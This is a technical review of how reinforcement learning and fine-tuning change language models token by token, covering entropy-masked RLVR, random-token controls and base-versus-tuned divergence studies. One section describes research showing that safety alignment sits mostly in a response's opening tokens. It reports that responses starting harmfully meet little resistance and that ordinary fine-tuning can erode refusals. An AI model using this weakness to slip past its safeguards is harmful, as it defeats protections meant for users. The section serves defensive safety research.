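Here $r_t^i$ is the probability ratio, $A^i$ the advantage of the answer and $H_t^i$ the entropy at position $t$, computed with the current model. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the entropy is at least the threshold $\tau_\rho$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold is chosen so that a share $\rho$ of the tokens in the batch passes, with $\rho$ set to 20% in the main experiments. Because tokens are ranked across the whole batch, the number selected from an answer can range from many to hardly any, depending on the entropy at its positions.

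In an invented example, a batch contains ten tokens from two answers to the same question. The right answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one.

| Answer | Token | Entropy | In the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Thus" | 1.20 | yes |
| Right | "x" | 0.30 | no |
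| Right | "=" | 0.01 | no |
| Right | "6" | 0.05 | no |
| Right | "." | 0.01 | no |
| Wrong | "Suppose" | 1.60 | yes |
| Wrong | "x" | 0.15 | no |
| Wrong | "=" | 0.02 | no |
| Wrong | "5" | 0.60 | no |
| Wrong | "." | 0.01 | no |

Two tokens pass, and the threshold is 1.20. At the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so the update follows

$$\frac{1}{10}\Big(\nabla \log P(\text{“Thus”}) - \nabla \log P(\text{“Suppose”})\Big).$$

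The update makes "Thus" more likely and "Suppose" less likely in their contexts. The token "5" made the second answer wrong, but the update leaves it out because its entropy is only the third highest. "Suppose" may have been a sensible way to begin. With many questions and many answers to each, such errors should partly average out, because sensible beginnings also occur in right answers.

The sum is still divided by all ten tokens, so each kept token has the same weight as in ordinary DAPO, 0.1, and the mask only removes the others. Selective language modelling would divide the sum by the two kept tokens, giving each a weight of 0.5. The choice of divisor probably matters less than it seems, because training commonly uses Adam-type optimisers, which scale each step by the recent size of the gradient and so cancel most of a constant factor.

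### Results by model size

Wang and colleagues trained each of three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematical problems, once with all tokens in the update and once with only the 20% with the highest entropy. Answers could run to 20,480 tokens. Each model answered every evaluation question 16 times, and the scores are average accuracies.

| Model and test | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
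|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, AIME'24 | 55.83 | 63.54 | 9,644 | 12,198 |
| 32B, AIME'25 | 45.63 | 56.67 | 9,037 | 11,842 |
| 32B, average of six tests | 66.59 | 70.69 | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| 14B, AIME'24 | 45.21 | 50.42 | 7,945 | 11,814 |
| 14B, AIME'25 | 38.13 | 42.92 | 7,057 | 12,060 |
| 14B, average of six tests | 61.40 | 64.39 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| 8B, AIME'24 | 33.33 | 34.58 | 6,885 | 9,494 |
| 8B, AIME'25 | 25.42 | 26.25 | 5,916 | 8,120 |
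| 8B, average of six tests | 53.71 | 54.23 | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The smallest model did about as well when trained on a fifth of the tokens as on all of them, and the two larger models did better. The improvement was mostly on competition problems. On MATH500 and Minerva, two other maths benchmarks, the largest model gained only 0.52 and 0.12 points. Each edition of AIME has 30 problems, so its gain of 11.04 points on AIME'25 amounts to 3.3 more problems solved on average. Using sixteen attempts per problem removes much of the luck in sampling answers, but not the luck in the training run. Wang and colleagues interpret the larger gains in larger models as a scaling trend, though they compared only three model sizes.

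All three models also wrote longer answers after selective training, by 24% at 32B, 61% at 14B and 37% at 8B. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to check its work, which could explain part of the gains. It can't explain all of them, because the 8B model barely improved and the 14B model, whose answers grew most, didn't gain most. The accuracy figures also don't account for the extra computation that longer answers require. Wang and colleagues later raised the length limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training the selective 32B model, which brought its AIME'24 score to 68.12. They report no such extension for the model trained on all tokens, so the selection may not have contributed to this further gain.

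They also varied the share of tokens used for training. With the 8B model, it made little difference whether they kept 10%, 20% or 50%. With the larger models, keeping 10% did slightly worse than keeping 20%, and using all tokens did clearly worse. They also trained the 8B model on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. It performed far worse than with ordinary training, even though it learned from four times as many tokens as in the main run on the top 20%. This is the study's best evidence against training on low-entropy tokens, but it comes from the one model size at which leaving them out brought almost no benefit.

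Wang and colleagues also tested the method on programming problems and on a model other than Qwen. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 32B models trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens from mathematical answers beat the one trained on all tokens, though scores varied so much during training that they plotted a moving average. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only about 1% of the training problems and soon began repeating words, so they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B and then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems. Training on the selected tokens again led to higher scores and longer answers. But both versions scored so low on AIME'24 that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing than those with Qwen.

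### How large an update each token makes

The paper contains no calculation of why the low-entropy tokens should matter so little, but the formula for the gradient suggests one reason. Suppose the model samples token $k$ from the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_V$. The gradient of $\log p_k$ is $1 - p_k$ on the logit of the sampled token and $-p_j$ on the logit of every other token $j$. The sum of the squares is

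$$(1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j^2 = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2.$$

Since the model samples token $k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected value is

$$\sum_k p_k\Big(1 - 2p_k + \sum_j p_j^2\Big) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

For an even choice between two tokens this is 0.5. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.0198, about 25 times less.

The expected squared gradient at a position can't exceed the position's entropy, because $-\log p$ is never smaller than $1-p$. It is therefore below 0.01 at the half of all positions with less than 0.01 nats of entropy. Dropping these positions removes very little gradient. In a thousand tokens of reasoning, the 506 or so of them contribute at most about 5 units in total, while the 200 positions with the highest entropy contribute around 100 if each contributes about 0.5.

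The mask also drops the 30% of tokens with entropy between 0.01 and 0.672 nats, which could still contribute a good deal to the gradient under the bound. Gradient size is therefore a stronger argument for leaving out half of the tokens than for leaving out 80%.

At low-entropy positions, the squared gradient is also usually very small and occasionally very large, which the expected value does not show. At the position with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.0002 if the model samples the likely token and 1.96 if it samples the unlikely one. The unlikely token is sampled once in a hundred times on average but accounts for 99% of the expected value, and its squared gradient is almost four times that of an even choice. At positions with entropy below 0.01 nats, the model samples a token other than the most likely one at most 0.13% of the time, which still allows up to six or seven such tokens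 in an answer of 10,000 tokens.

An entropy mask removes these large updates along with the small ones. Some of the large updates come from mistakes, such as a wrong digit, which shouldn't be reinforced just because the final answer was right. Others may be worth learning from. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compares the 1% of sampled tokens with the lowest probability to the 1% at the highest-entropy positions. The low-probability tokens often include "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", while "sqrt", "times" and line breaks dominate the high-entropy ones. A model may write an unlikely "Wait" at a low-entropy position and then find a mistake in its algebra. The mask would discard that token even though it led to the correction.

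Squared size is also an imperfect guide to influence, because it ignores the gradients' directions. In the example, the gradient has a length of 0.014 for the likely token and 0.71 for an even choice, so fifty of the small gradients add up to about one large one if they all point the same way. Large gradients that point in different directions can partly or fully cancel.

Information theory leads to a similar conclusion. Knowing that an answer earned its reward can change the probability assigned to each token at a given position. If "factor" tends to lead to right answers and "expand" to wrong ones, the probabilities shift towards "factor". *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives a bound that rules out large expected shifts at low-entropy positions, because a choice that was almost certain beforehand can carry little information about success. High entropy allows a large expected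 shift but doesn't guarantee one, since the choice between "thus" and "so" can have high entropy and no effect on the reward.

### The exploration explanation

Wang and colleagues suggest that exploration explains how a model could do better without training on the low-entropy tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the answers it samples. If training makes it certain too early, its answers to a question become alike, and it can't earn a reward for a good method that it no longer tries.

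Average entropy over all tokens stayed higher during training in the runs that used the top 20% of tokens by entropy than in those that used the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them. It was much lower in the run on the bottom 80%. The paper's interpretation is that a critical group of uncertain tokens sustains exploration, and that adding low-entropy tokens interferes with it.

For the same reason, Wang and colleagues prefer DAPO's wide upper clipping limit to an entropy bonus, a common reinforcement learning term that rewards a model for being uncertain. A bonus raises entropy everywhere, including at positions where the model is completing a word or formula. The wider limit lets a token gain more probability before the update stops, and they observed that tokens with high probability ratios tend to occur at high-entropy positions. They also conjecture that preserved entropy explains why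 reinforcement learning often generalises better than SFT, which trains the model to put all its probability on one given token at each position. They did not test this with an SFT experiment.

The explanation is plausible, but some of the results fit it only with extra assumptions. If low-entropy tokens limit exploration, keeping only the top 10% should have preserved at least as much entropy as keeping 20%, but it preserved less. Wang and colleagues answer that the stricter mask also removes useful tokens. Selection also kept entropy higher in the 8B model, but that model hardly improved, and they suppose it was too small to benefit. Both assumptions may be right, but together they let the explanation fit almost any result.

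The gradient formula doesn't settle this either. Rewarding the likely token at a confident position makes the model more confident, but penalising that token in a wrong answer makes it less confident, and the net effect depends on which is stronger. A better test would keep entropy equal in both runs by some other means and check whether the advantage of selection disappears.

### Would any 20% have done?

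Wang and colleagues conclude that RLVR works primarily by optimising the high-entropy tokens. In their introduction, they go further and attribute nearly all of the gains to these tokens. The main comparison shows only that the high-entropy tokens are enough to produce the gains. If other sets of tokens would also have been enough, this result is weak evidence of where the signal lies. In the reverse experiment, removing the high-entropy tokens lowered performance, which gives some support to their conclusion. But it also removed most of the gradient, and the model might have caught up with longer training.

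Wang and colleagues report no control run on a random 20% of the tokens. They also report no repeated training runs, without which differences of a few points are hard to trust. Random selection has been a strong competitor elsewhere. In SFT, it lost only 0.1 to 1 point. In the related task of shortening chains of thought, *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that pruning reasoning steps by entropy had no consistent advantage over pruning them at random.

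There is a good reason to expect a random fifth to do well in RLVR too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, work out how far the gradient from a random subset strays from the full one. If each of $T$ tokens stays in the update with probability $p$, the expected squared distance is roughly

$$\frac{1-p}{pT}\,\bar{V},$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the average squared size of one token's gradient. For $p = 0.2$ the factor is $4/T$. A batch in reinforcement learning can contain a million tokens or more, and the error shrinks accordingly. On average, the random subset points in the same direction as the full set. A subset chosen by entropy need not, and this is what makes the comparison between them informative.

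Two groups have since run the control several times, both with DAPO. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base. In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can also read images, on 54,400 written math problems.

| Tokens in the update | Jin and colleagues, AIME'24 | Li, Wu and colleagues, AIME | Li, Wu and colleagues, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
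| All | 19.98 | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 21.38 | 1.84 | 34.35 |
| Random 20% | 16.42 | 8.12 | 33.70 |

Both groups confirm that training on the top 20% can match full training overall in models of this size. They disagree about training on a random 20%. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, selecting tokens by entropy beat random selection by 5 points, and the worst of three entropy runs (20.01) scored well above the best of three random ones (17.20). This is good evidence that selecting by entropy helps. The 1.4-point lead over full training is much less certain. The spreads that Jin and colleagues report as standard deviations are variances, and the standard error of the lead, computed from three runs on each side, is about 0.8 points.

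In the experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues, random selection came within 0.7 points of full training on average, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. The entropy mask did better than random selection on MATH and Minerva but worse on AIME, where Wang and colleagues had found their largest gains. However, the AIME differences come from very few problems, because all of these models scored low on that test. Training on all tokens from the same base model gave 5.83 in these experiments, compared with 33.33 on AIME'24 and 25.42 on AIME'25 in those by Wang and colleagues.

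The set-ups also differ in ways that could affect the results. Li, Wu and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens and accepted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly. They picked the top 20% within each answer instead of across the batch, and they divided the loss by the number of kept tokens.

The random runs of Jin and colleagues also look odd. Training on a random 80% of the tokens gave a score of 17.40, 2.6 points below full training and only one point above a random 20%. By the formula, an 80% sample has a sixteenth of the squared error of a 20% sample and should perform almost the same as the full set. Their random masks may have hurt training in some other way. If so, the 5-point gap exaggerates the benefit of selecting tokens by entropy.

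In a separate, smaller set-up, Li, Wu and colleagues found a final accuracy of 42.60 when training on a random 20% of tokens and 43.55 when training on all tokens. They describe this as recovering 97.8% of the full score. The share of the improvement recovered must be lower, since the base model would have scored above zero without any training. The random run also lagged behind in reward during training.

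Jin and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of their model on about 2,100 visual problems and averaged its scores on five benchmarks over three runs. The average was 56.53 after training on all tokens, 56.24 with the 20% highest in entropy and 56.04 with a random 20%. The scores they list for the model before this training average 52.18, so a random fifth of the tokens brought almost nine tenths of the gain, and choosing them by entropy added only 0.20 points. They attribute the weak result to tokens that depend on the image but have low entropy, because the model identifies what is in the image with high confidence.

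The choice of which 20% of tokens to train on matters. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the 20% with the lowest entropy. It scored close to the minimum on most measures, and its answers shrank to almost nothing. Another model, trained on the first 20% of each answer, also hardly learned. The result for the lowest-entropy tokens is consistent with the gradient calculation. Almost all the gradient left at low-entropy positions comes from rare tokens, and dividing the loss by the number of kept tokens gives those rare tokens more weight.

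Most of these findings would make sense if, in written mathematics, the signal in RLVR lies mainly at high-entropy tokens and the answers repeat it many times. A random 20% of tokens contains about a fifth of the high-entropy ones, and the model could learn from those even when they are mixed with tokens that contribute little. It would learn almost nothing from the lowest-entropy tokens alone. If this explanation is right, training does not require any particular 20% of an answer.

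The account doesn't explain why larger models should improve when the low-entropy tokens are dropped. Neither replication tested models above 8 billion parameters in these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues also found almost no improvement at that size. The evidence for their average gains of 3 to 4 points at 14B and 32B is still limited to single runs without a random control.

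## Comparing models before and after tuning, token by token

The masking experiments changed which tokens a model trains on and then measured the result. Researchers have also studied models after tuning by running a tuned model and its base model on the same text and comparing their next-token distributions at every position.

This comparison shows where training changed the model's predictions, which may not be at the tokens included in the loss. All positions share the same parameters, so an update on one token also changes predictions at others. A token can also be included in the loss at every step while its prediction barely changes, because the base model already predicted it. The comparison covers only the contexts that occur in the chosen text, so the results depend on who wrote that text.

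### The words that chat tuning changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023; not the Rho-1 team) compares chat models with their base models. The chat model answers a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, the base model then ranks all possible tokens, given the question and the preceding answer tokens. A position is "unshifted" if the chat model's token ranks first in the base model, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

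Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. For three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. One of the chat models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the other two only through SFT.

The words at shifted positions often set the tone or structure of an answer ("Thank", "However", "Here") or belong to refusals and warnings ("sorry", "cannot"). Words that carry knowledge are mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, as it did most of the details of the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

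They tested this by prompting the untuned base model with a general instruction and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. On their set of 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. This result is better evidence than the count of shifted positions, because the base model had to write the whole answer itself.

In the count, the base model only continues text that the chat model has already written. After "Thank you for asking! The", both models may agree on the next word, but an untuned model might never have begun that way. Lin and colleagues note that untuned models often repeat the question or invent new ones. Even with the chat model's words as context, the base model preferred a different token at 22.3% of positions. The two models may therefore not write similar answers, even though Lin and colleagues describe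 their behaviour at most positions as "nearly identical".

Comparing ranks also misses changes in confidence. If tuning raises the probability of the top token from 0.4 to 0.95, the position still counts as unshifted, although a model that samples its answers would now choose that token much more often.

The differences between the models shrank as the answers went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice ranked above fifth on average among the base model's predictions, and near the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1. Some of this convergence probably has little to do with tuning, since a longer context makes the next token easier for any model to predict.

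### Safety training and the opening tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar decline in the difference between base and aligned models on harmful requests. They took 330 such requests, had another model write harmful answers, and ran the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B over them. At each position they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions, which was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

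The aligned models usually open a refusal with a stock phrase. Llama-2-7B-Chat used one of two such phrases in 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their responses with a refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed on standard tests by changing little more than the opening words.

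If a response begins without a refusal, the later positions offer much less protection. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data. People don't normally write SFT examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what would follow one.

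This is a clear example of training on many tokens but changing the model's predictions at only a few. SFT includes every token of a refusal in the loss, and one typical refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long, but the base model could already predict much of such a refusal from its opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes this argument formally, covering both SFT and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. If the base model already continues a long enough opening consistently, the gradient at later positions is small, so the first update leaves the token distributions at those positions close to the base model's. The same reasoning then applies to the next update.

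Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the missing contexts to the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 safety examples, and in about half of them the refusal came after the beginning of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general behaviour. The model then diverged more from the base model at later positions and became more robust, while its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

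They also tested whether the opening tokens matter when someone fine-tunes an aligned model for a harmless purpose, which can weaken its safety by accident. Their method multiplies the gradient of each token's loss by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t) - \log P_\theta(y_t)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $P_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. Every weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more probable. The constant $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token's probability has grown by a factor of 2.72, its weight is therefore 0.24 if it is one of those four and 0.95 if it comes later.

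| Fine-tuning task for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful responses, ordinary SFT | Harmful responses, constrained SFT | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Before fine-tuning, 1.5% of the model's responses were harmful. Constraining fine-tuning mainly at five token positions prevented most of the damage to safety, and noticeably reduced performance only in mathematics. This experiment is stronger evidence than the divergence curves because it changes how much the model learns from particular tokens. On Gemma, however, ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks did almost no damage, so there was little to prevent.

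Later studies confirm that safety training often concentrates its changes at the start of a response, but they also show that the changes can extend further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less probable each token of an unsafe response becomes after alignment. At positions 20 to 100, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with a staged training method. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made a typical token in that range about 27 times less probable, so even "shallow" alignment had a considerable effect on later tokens.

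Where the changes occur can also depend on the format of the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the trained model writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before it replies. Its divergence from an unaligned version trained in the same format is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Both versions differ sharply from the base model from the first token on, because the base model starts answering immediately. Whether the first token looks important therefore depends on which model is used for comparison.

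These curves describe only a model's outputs, and a model can compute something without showing it in the next token. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's activations at these tokens clearly indicate whether the content is harmful, even deep into the response, while activations at the surrounding tokens indicate it much less. The opening-token finding therefore describes where safety training changes a model's outputs, but the model may still represent harm at positions where training barely changed its predictions.

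### What reinforcement learning changes

In March 2026, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba applied the same kind of comparison to RLVR in *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models that other researchers had trained from it, one with DAPO and the other, SimpleRL, with GRPO and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They generated 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem with each trained model, then ran the base model on those answers.

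They measured the difference at each position by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two models' next-token distributions is 0 if the distributions match and 0.693 if they share no tokens, and it doesn't depend on which model comes first. More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero under DAPO, and more than 98% did under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found similarly sparse changes in two smaller Qwen models and in Mistral-Small-24B, on science questions as well as mathematics.

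Whether a divergence is near zero depends partly on how the models sampled. They used a common rule that keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of 0.7. Meng and colleagues computed most of their divergences after this truncation. Some invented cases with two possible tokens show how truncation affects the divergence.

| Base model | Trained model | JS, full distributions | JS after truncation |
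|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.164 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.397 | 0.693 |

If both models give the same token a probability of at least 0.7, the truncated divergence is exactly zero, however much more confident training has made the model. This is reasonable for predicting what the models will write under that sampling rule, but it hides some learning. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions and report that the changes were still sparse. The second row shows a different limitation. Training has changed which of the two tokens is more likely, but the divergence is small because both were already likely.

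Averaged over many answers, the divergence was highest near the beginning, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual answers varied widely, with isolated peaks throughout. The most divergent positions often held ordinary function words, reasoning words or pieces of equations, while numerals and operators were common among the least divergent. But the word alone is a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "The" was among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions, although the two models nearly agreed at most of its occurrences.

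### Changes at confident positions

The positions that training left unchanged were mostly ones where the base model was already confident. This agrees with the reasoning behind training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens. The positions that changed fit that reasoning less well. SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also changed many low-entropy predictions, so it could overturn choices in which the base model was confident.

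DAPO's wider upper clipping limit seems to be one reason. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the usual limit of 1.28 and with a stricter one of 1.20. More positions changed with the wider limit, and more of them were positions where the base model had been confident, but the largest changes were smaller than with the stricter limit. The limit matters most for unlikely tokens. If every round of sampling and training raised a token's probability as far as the limit allows, getting from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 rounds with the wider limit and 22 with the stricter one.

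An entropy mask would leave many of these confident positions out of the update. The predictions there might still change, because updates at uncertain positions can alter them through the shared parameters. Testing this would require running the same comparison on a model trained with the mask.

### Denser changes under supervised fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, making five passes over the data. SFT changed many more positions than DAPO did, and divergence stayed elevated throughout the answers. The fine-tuned model also more often favored tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability. Not all fine-tuning, therefore, produces sparse changes.

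SFT also moved the parameters further than reinforcement learning did. Meng and colleagues divided the total absolute change in the weights by the sum of their absolute values before and after training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 0.00143 after reinforcement learning and 0.00347 after SFT. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratios were 0.00136 and 0.00944. Both methods used the same number of examples and training steps, but the size of each step also affects how far the weights move.

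It is hard to tell how much of the contrast between RLVR and SFT comes from the training method and how much from the text. The answers used in RLVR already resemble what the model would write, whereas the SFT data came from another model with its own style. Lin and colleagues found few shifted positions in two chat models trained with SFT, which suggests that SFT does not necessarily change many positions, although they measured shifts by token rank instead of divergence.

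*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a different method and also supports a difference between reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning and those distilled from another model's solutions. It leaves the base model's weights unchanged and steers its internal activations at some tokens to trigger particular reasoning behaviours. This steering reproduced the reinforcement-learning models better than the distilled ones. The paper interprets this to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation also teaches or refines the abilities themselves.

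### Swapping tokens between the models

A sparse change might still be unimportant, so Meng and colleagues tested what the changed positions do for accuracy. In their forward experiment, the base model writes an answer and the trained model occasionally supplies a token. For each new token, a program does the following:

1. It runs both models on the text written so far and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their distributions.
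2. If the divergence is at or below a threshold, it samples the next token from the base model.
3. If the divergence is above the threshold, it samples the next token from the trained model.
4. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure. After a set number of interventions, the base model finishes the answer alone.

In the reverse experiment, the trained model generates the text and the base model intervenes. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The table excludes interventions where both models would have chosen the same token, since these change nothing.

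| Test and trained model | Direction | Share of tokens changed | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | forward | 3.86% | 38 | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | reverse | 5% | 29 | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | forward | 7.8% | 280 | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | reverse | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
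| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | forward | 1.53% | 13 | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | reverse | 4.73% | 31 | 12.71% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | forward | 6.47% | 230 | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | reverse | 9.89% | 181 | 32% | below 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, using 38 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model raised the base model to the SimpleRL model's accuracy, and putting 29 base-model tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers undid the gain. DAPO had improved the model more, and transferring or removing its effect took several times as many tokens. On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model outscored the SimpleRL model by less than half a problem.

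Accuracy changed gradually as the number of interventions grew. The first few measurably raised or lowered it, even though a single model wrote the rest of the answer. The gains therefore don't depend on one decisive token per solution. Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR works by changing a small set of decisions that steer the reasoning.

A control experiment replaced tokens at random positions, and accuracy rose much more slowly. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the two models agree at almost every position, so most random replacements put back the same token but still count as replacements. A stricter control would compare equal numbers of tokens that actually changed.

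### What a swap can show

The trained model could have contributed a lot of information even though few tokens were swapped. It processed all the preceding text at every token, and the program used its predictions to decide both where to intervene and which token to insert. The positions also differ from one answer to the next, so no one could have picked out a fixed set of 38 tokens before training.

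Part of the recovery also follows from the design. Write $P_{\text{mix}}$ for the probability of whole answers under forward swapping and $P_{\text{RL}}$ for their probability under the trained model. If the program intervenes wherever the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, with no cap on the number of interventions, the appendix to *Sparse but Critical* proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{RL}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

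where $N_0$ is the number of positions without an intervention. The proof adds up the divergence at each position. It is zero where the trained model supplies the token and at most $\varepsilon$ elsewhere. With a low enough threshold, the mixture must therefore behave like the trained model. At the thresholds actually used, the bound is too loose to predict this. For example, a threshold of 0.03 and 900 untouched positions allow a total of 27 nats. So the experiment did find out something that the mathematics doesn't guarantee, namely how few interventions were enough.

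The reverse result is harder to interpret because the reverse answers also appear to be shorter. Dividing the number of changed tokens by their share gives a rough average length on AIME 2024 of 1,000 tokens for SimpleRL's forward answers and 600 for its reverse ones. For DAPO, the averages are about 3,600 and 1,700. The base model's tokens may have made the trained model stop sooner or write shorter solutions, which would lower accuracy even if no individual token was a bad mathematical choice.

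Meng and colleagues found that the base model's substitutes were mostly plausible and that a human reader would often see no difference in meaning, yet accuracy still fell. They interpret this to mean that small differences in wording can send a model down different paths. The trained model may also work best in its own style of text, and some swaps may merely disturb that style. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

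### Which score finds the tokens that matter

The same team repeated the forward experiment with other ways of choosing positions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the base model's entropy, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the models, and the signed difference

$$\Delta \log p = \log P_{\text{RL}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

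When the base model samples a token with a strongly negative difference, the program replaces it with one from the trained model. On AIME 2024, replacing between 5% and 30% of tokens was enough to match the trained model, depending on the pair of models and the score used to choose tokens. Choosing tokens by the signed difference took the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by divergence and then entropy.

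This order reflects how much information each score uses. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is the same whichever token the base model sampled. The signed difference is +0.59 for the token that training favoured and −1.61 for the other, so it can be used to leave a good token unchanged. Entropy uses only the base model, so it doesn't measure where training changed the distribution or which token training favoured. Even so, its last place shows that the base model's uncertainty is only a rough guide to the changes that matter for accuracy.

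The paper also emphasises that the signed difference separates text by the two models, while histograms of entropy and divergence look nearly the same for both. The separation follows largely from the definition of the signed difference. Its average can't be negative in text sampled from the trained model, where it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the trained to the base model, and it can't be positive in text sampled from the base model.

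*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a larger gap between the models. Qwen3-0.6B-Base writes the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model supplies individual tokens. Replacing tokens at about 8% of positions recovered most of the large model's reasoning performance and beat the tuned version of the small model. The models' disagreements clustered in the first fifth of the answers. Words that a simple classifier labelled as planning made up 1.89% of all tokens but 14.13% of the 1% of tokens with the most disagreement.

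The reasoning model has more than ten times as many parameters as the base model, so these disagreements reflect differences in size as well as training. Many of the inserted tokens may carry knowledge that the small model could not have gained from tuning. Shen and colleagues also stress that the models disagree where the base model is uncertain. Some of this overlap is built into their main score, the cross-entropy between the two distributions, because it includes the base model's entropy.

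The disagreement score contained information that entropy lacked. Averaged over the 100 highest-scoring tokens in each answer, it was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one in 77.3% of pairs on MATH500, compared with 71.8% for entropy. On GSM8K the figures were 85.1% and 81.7%.

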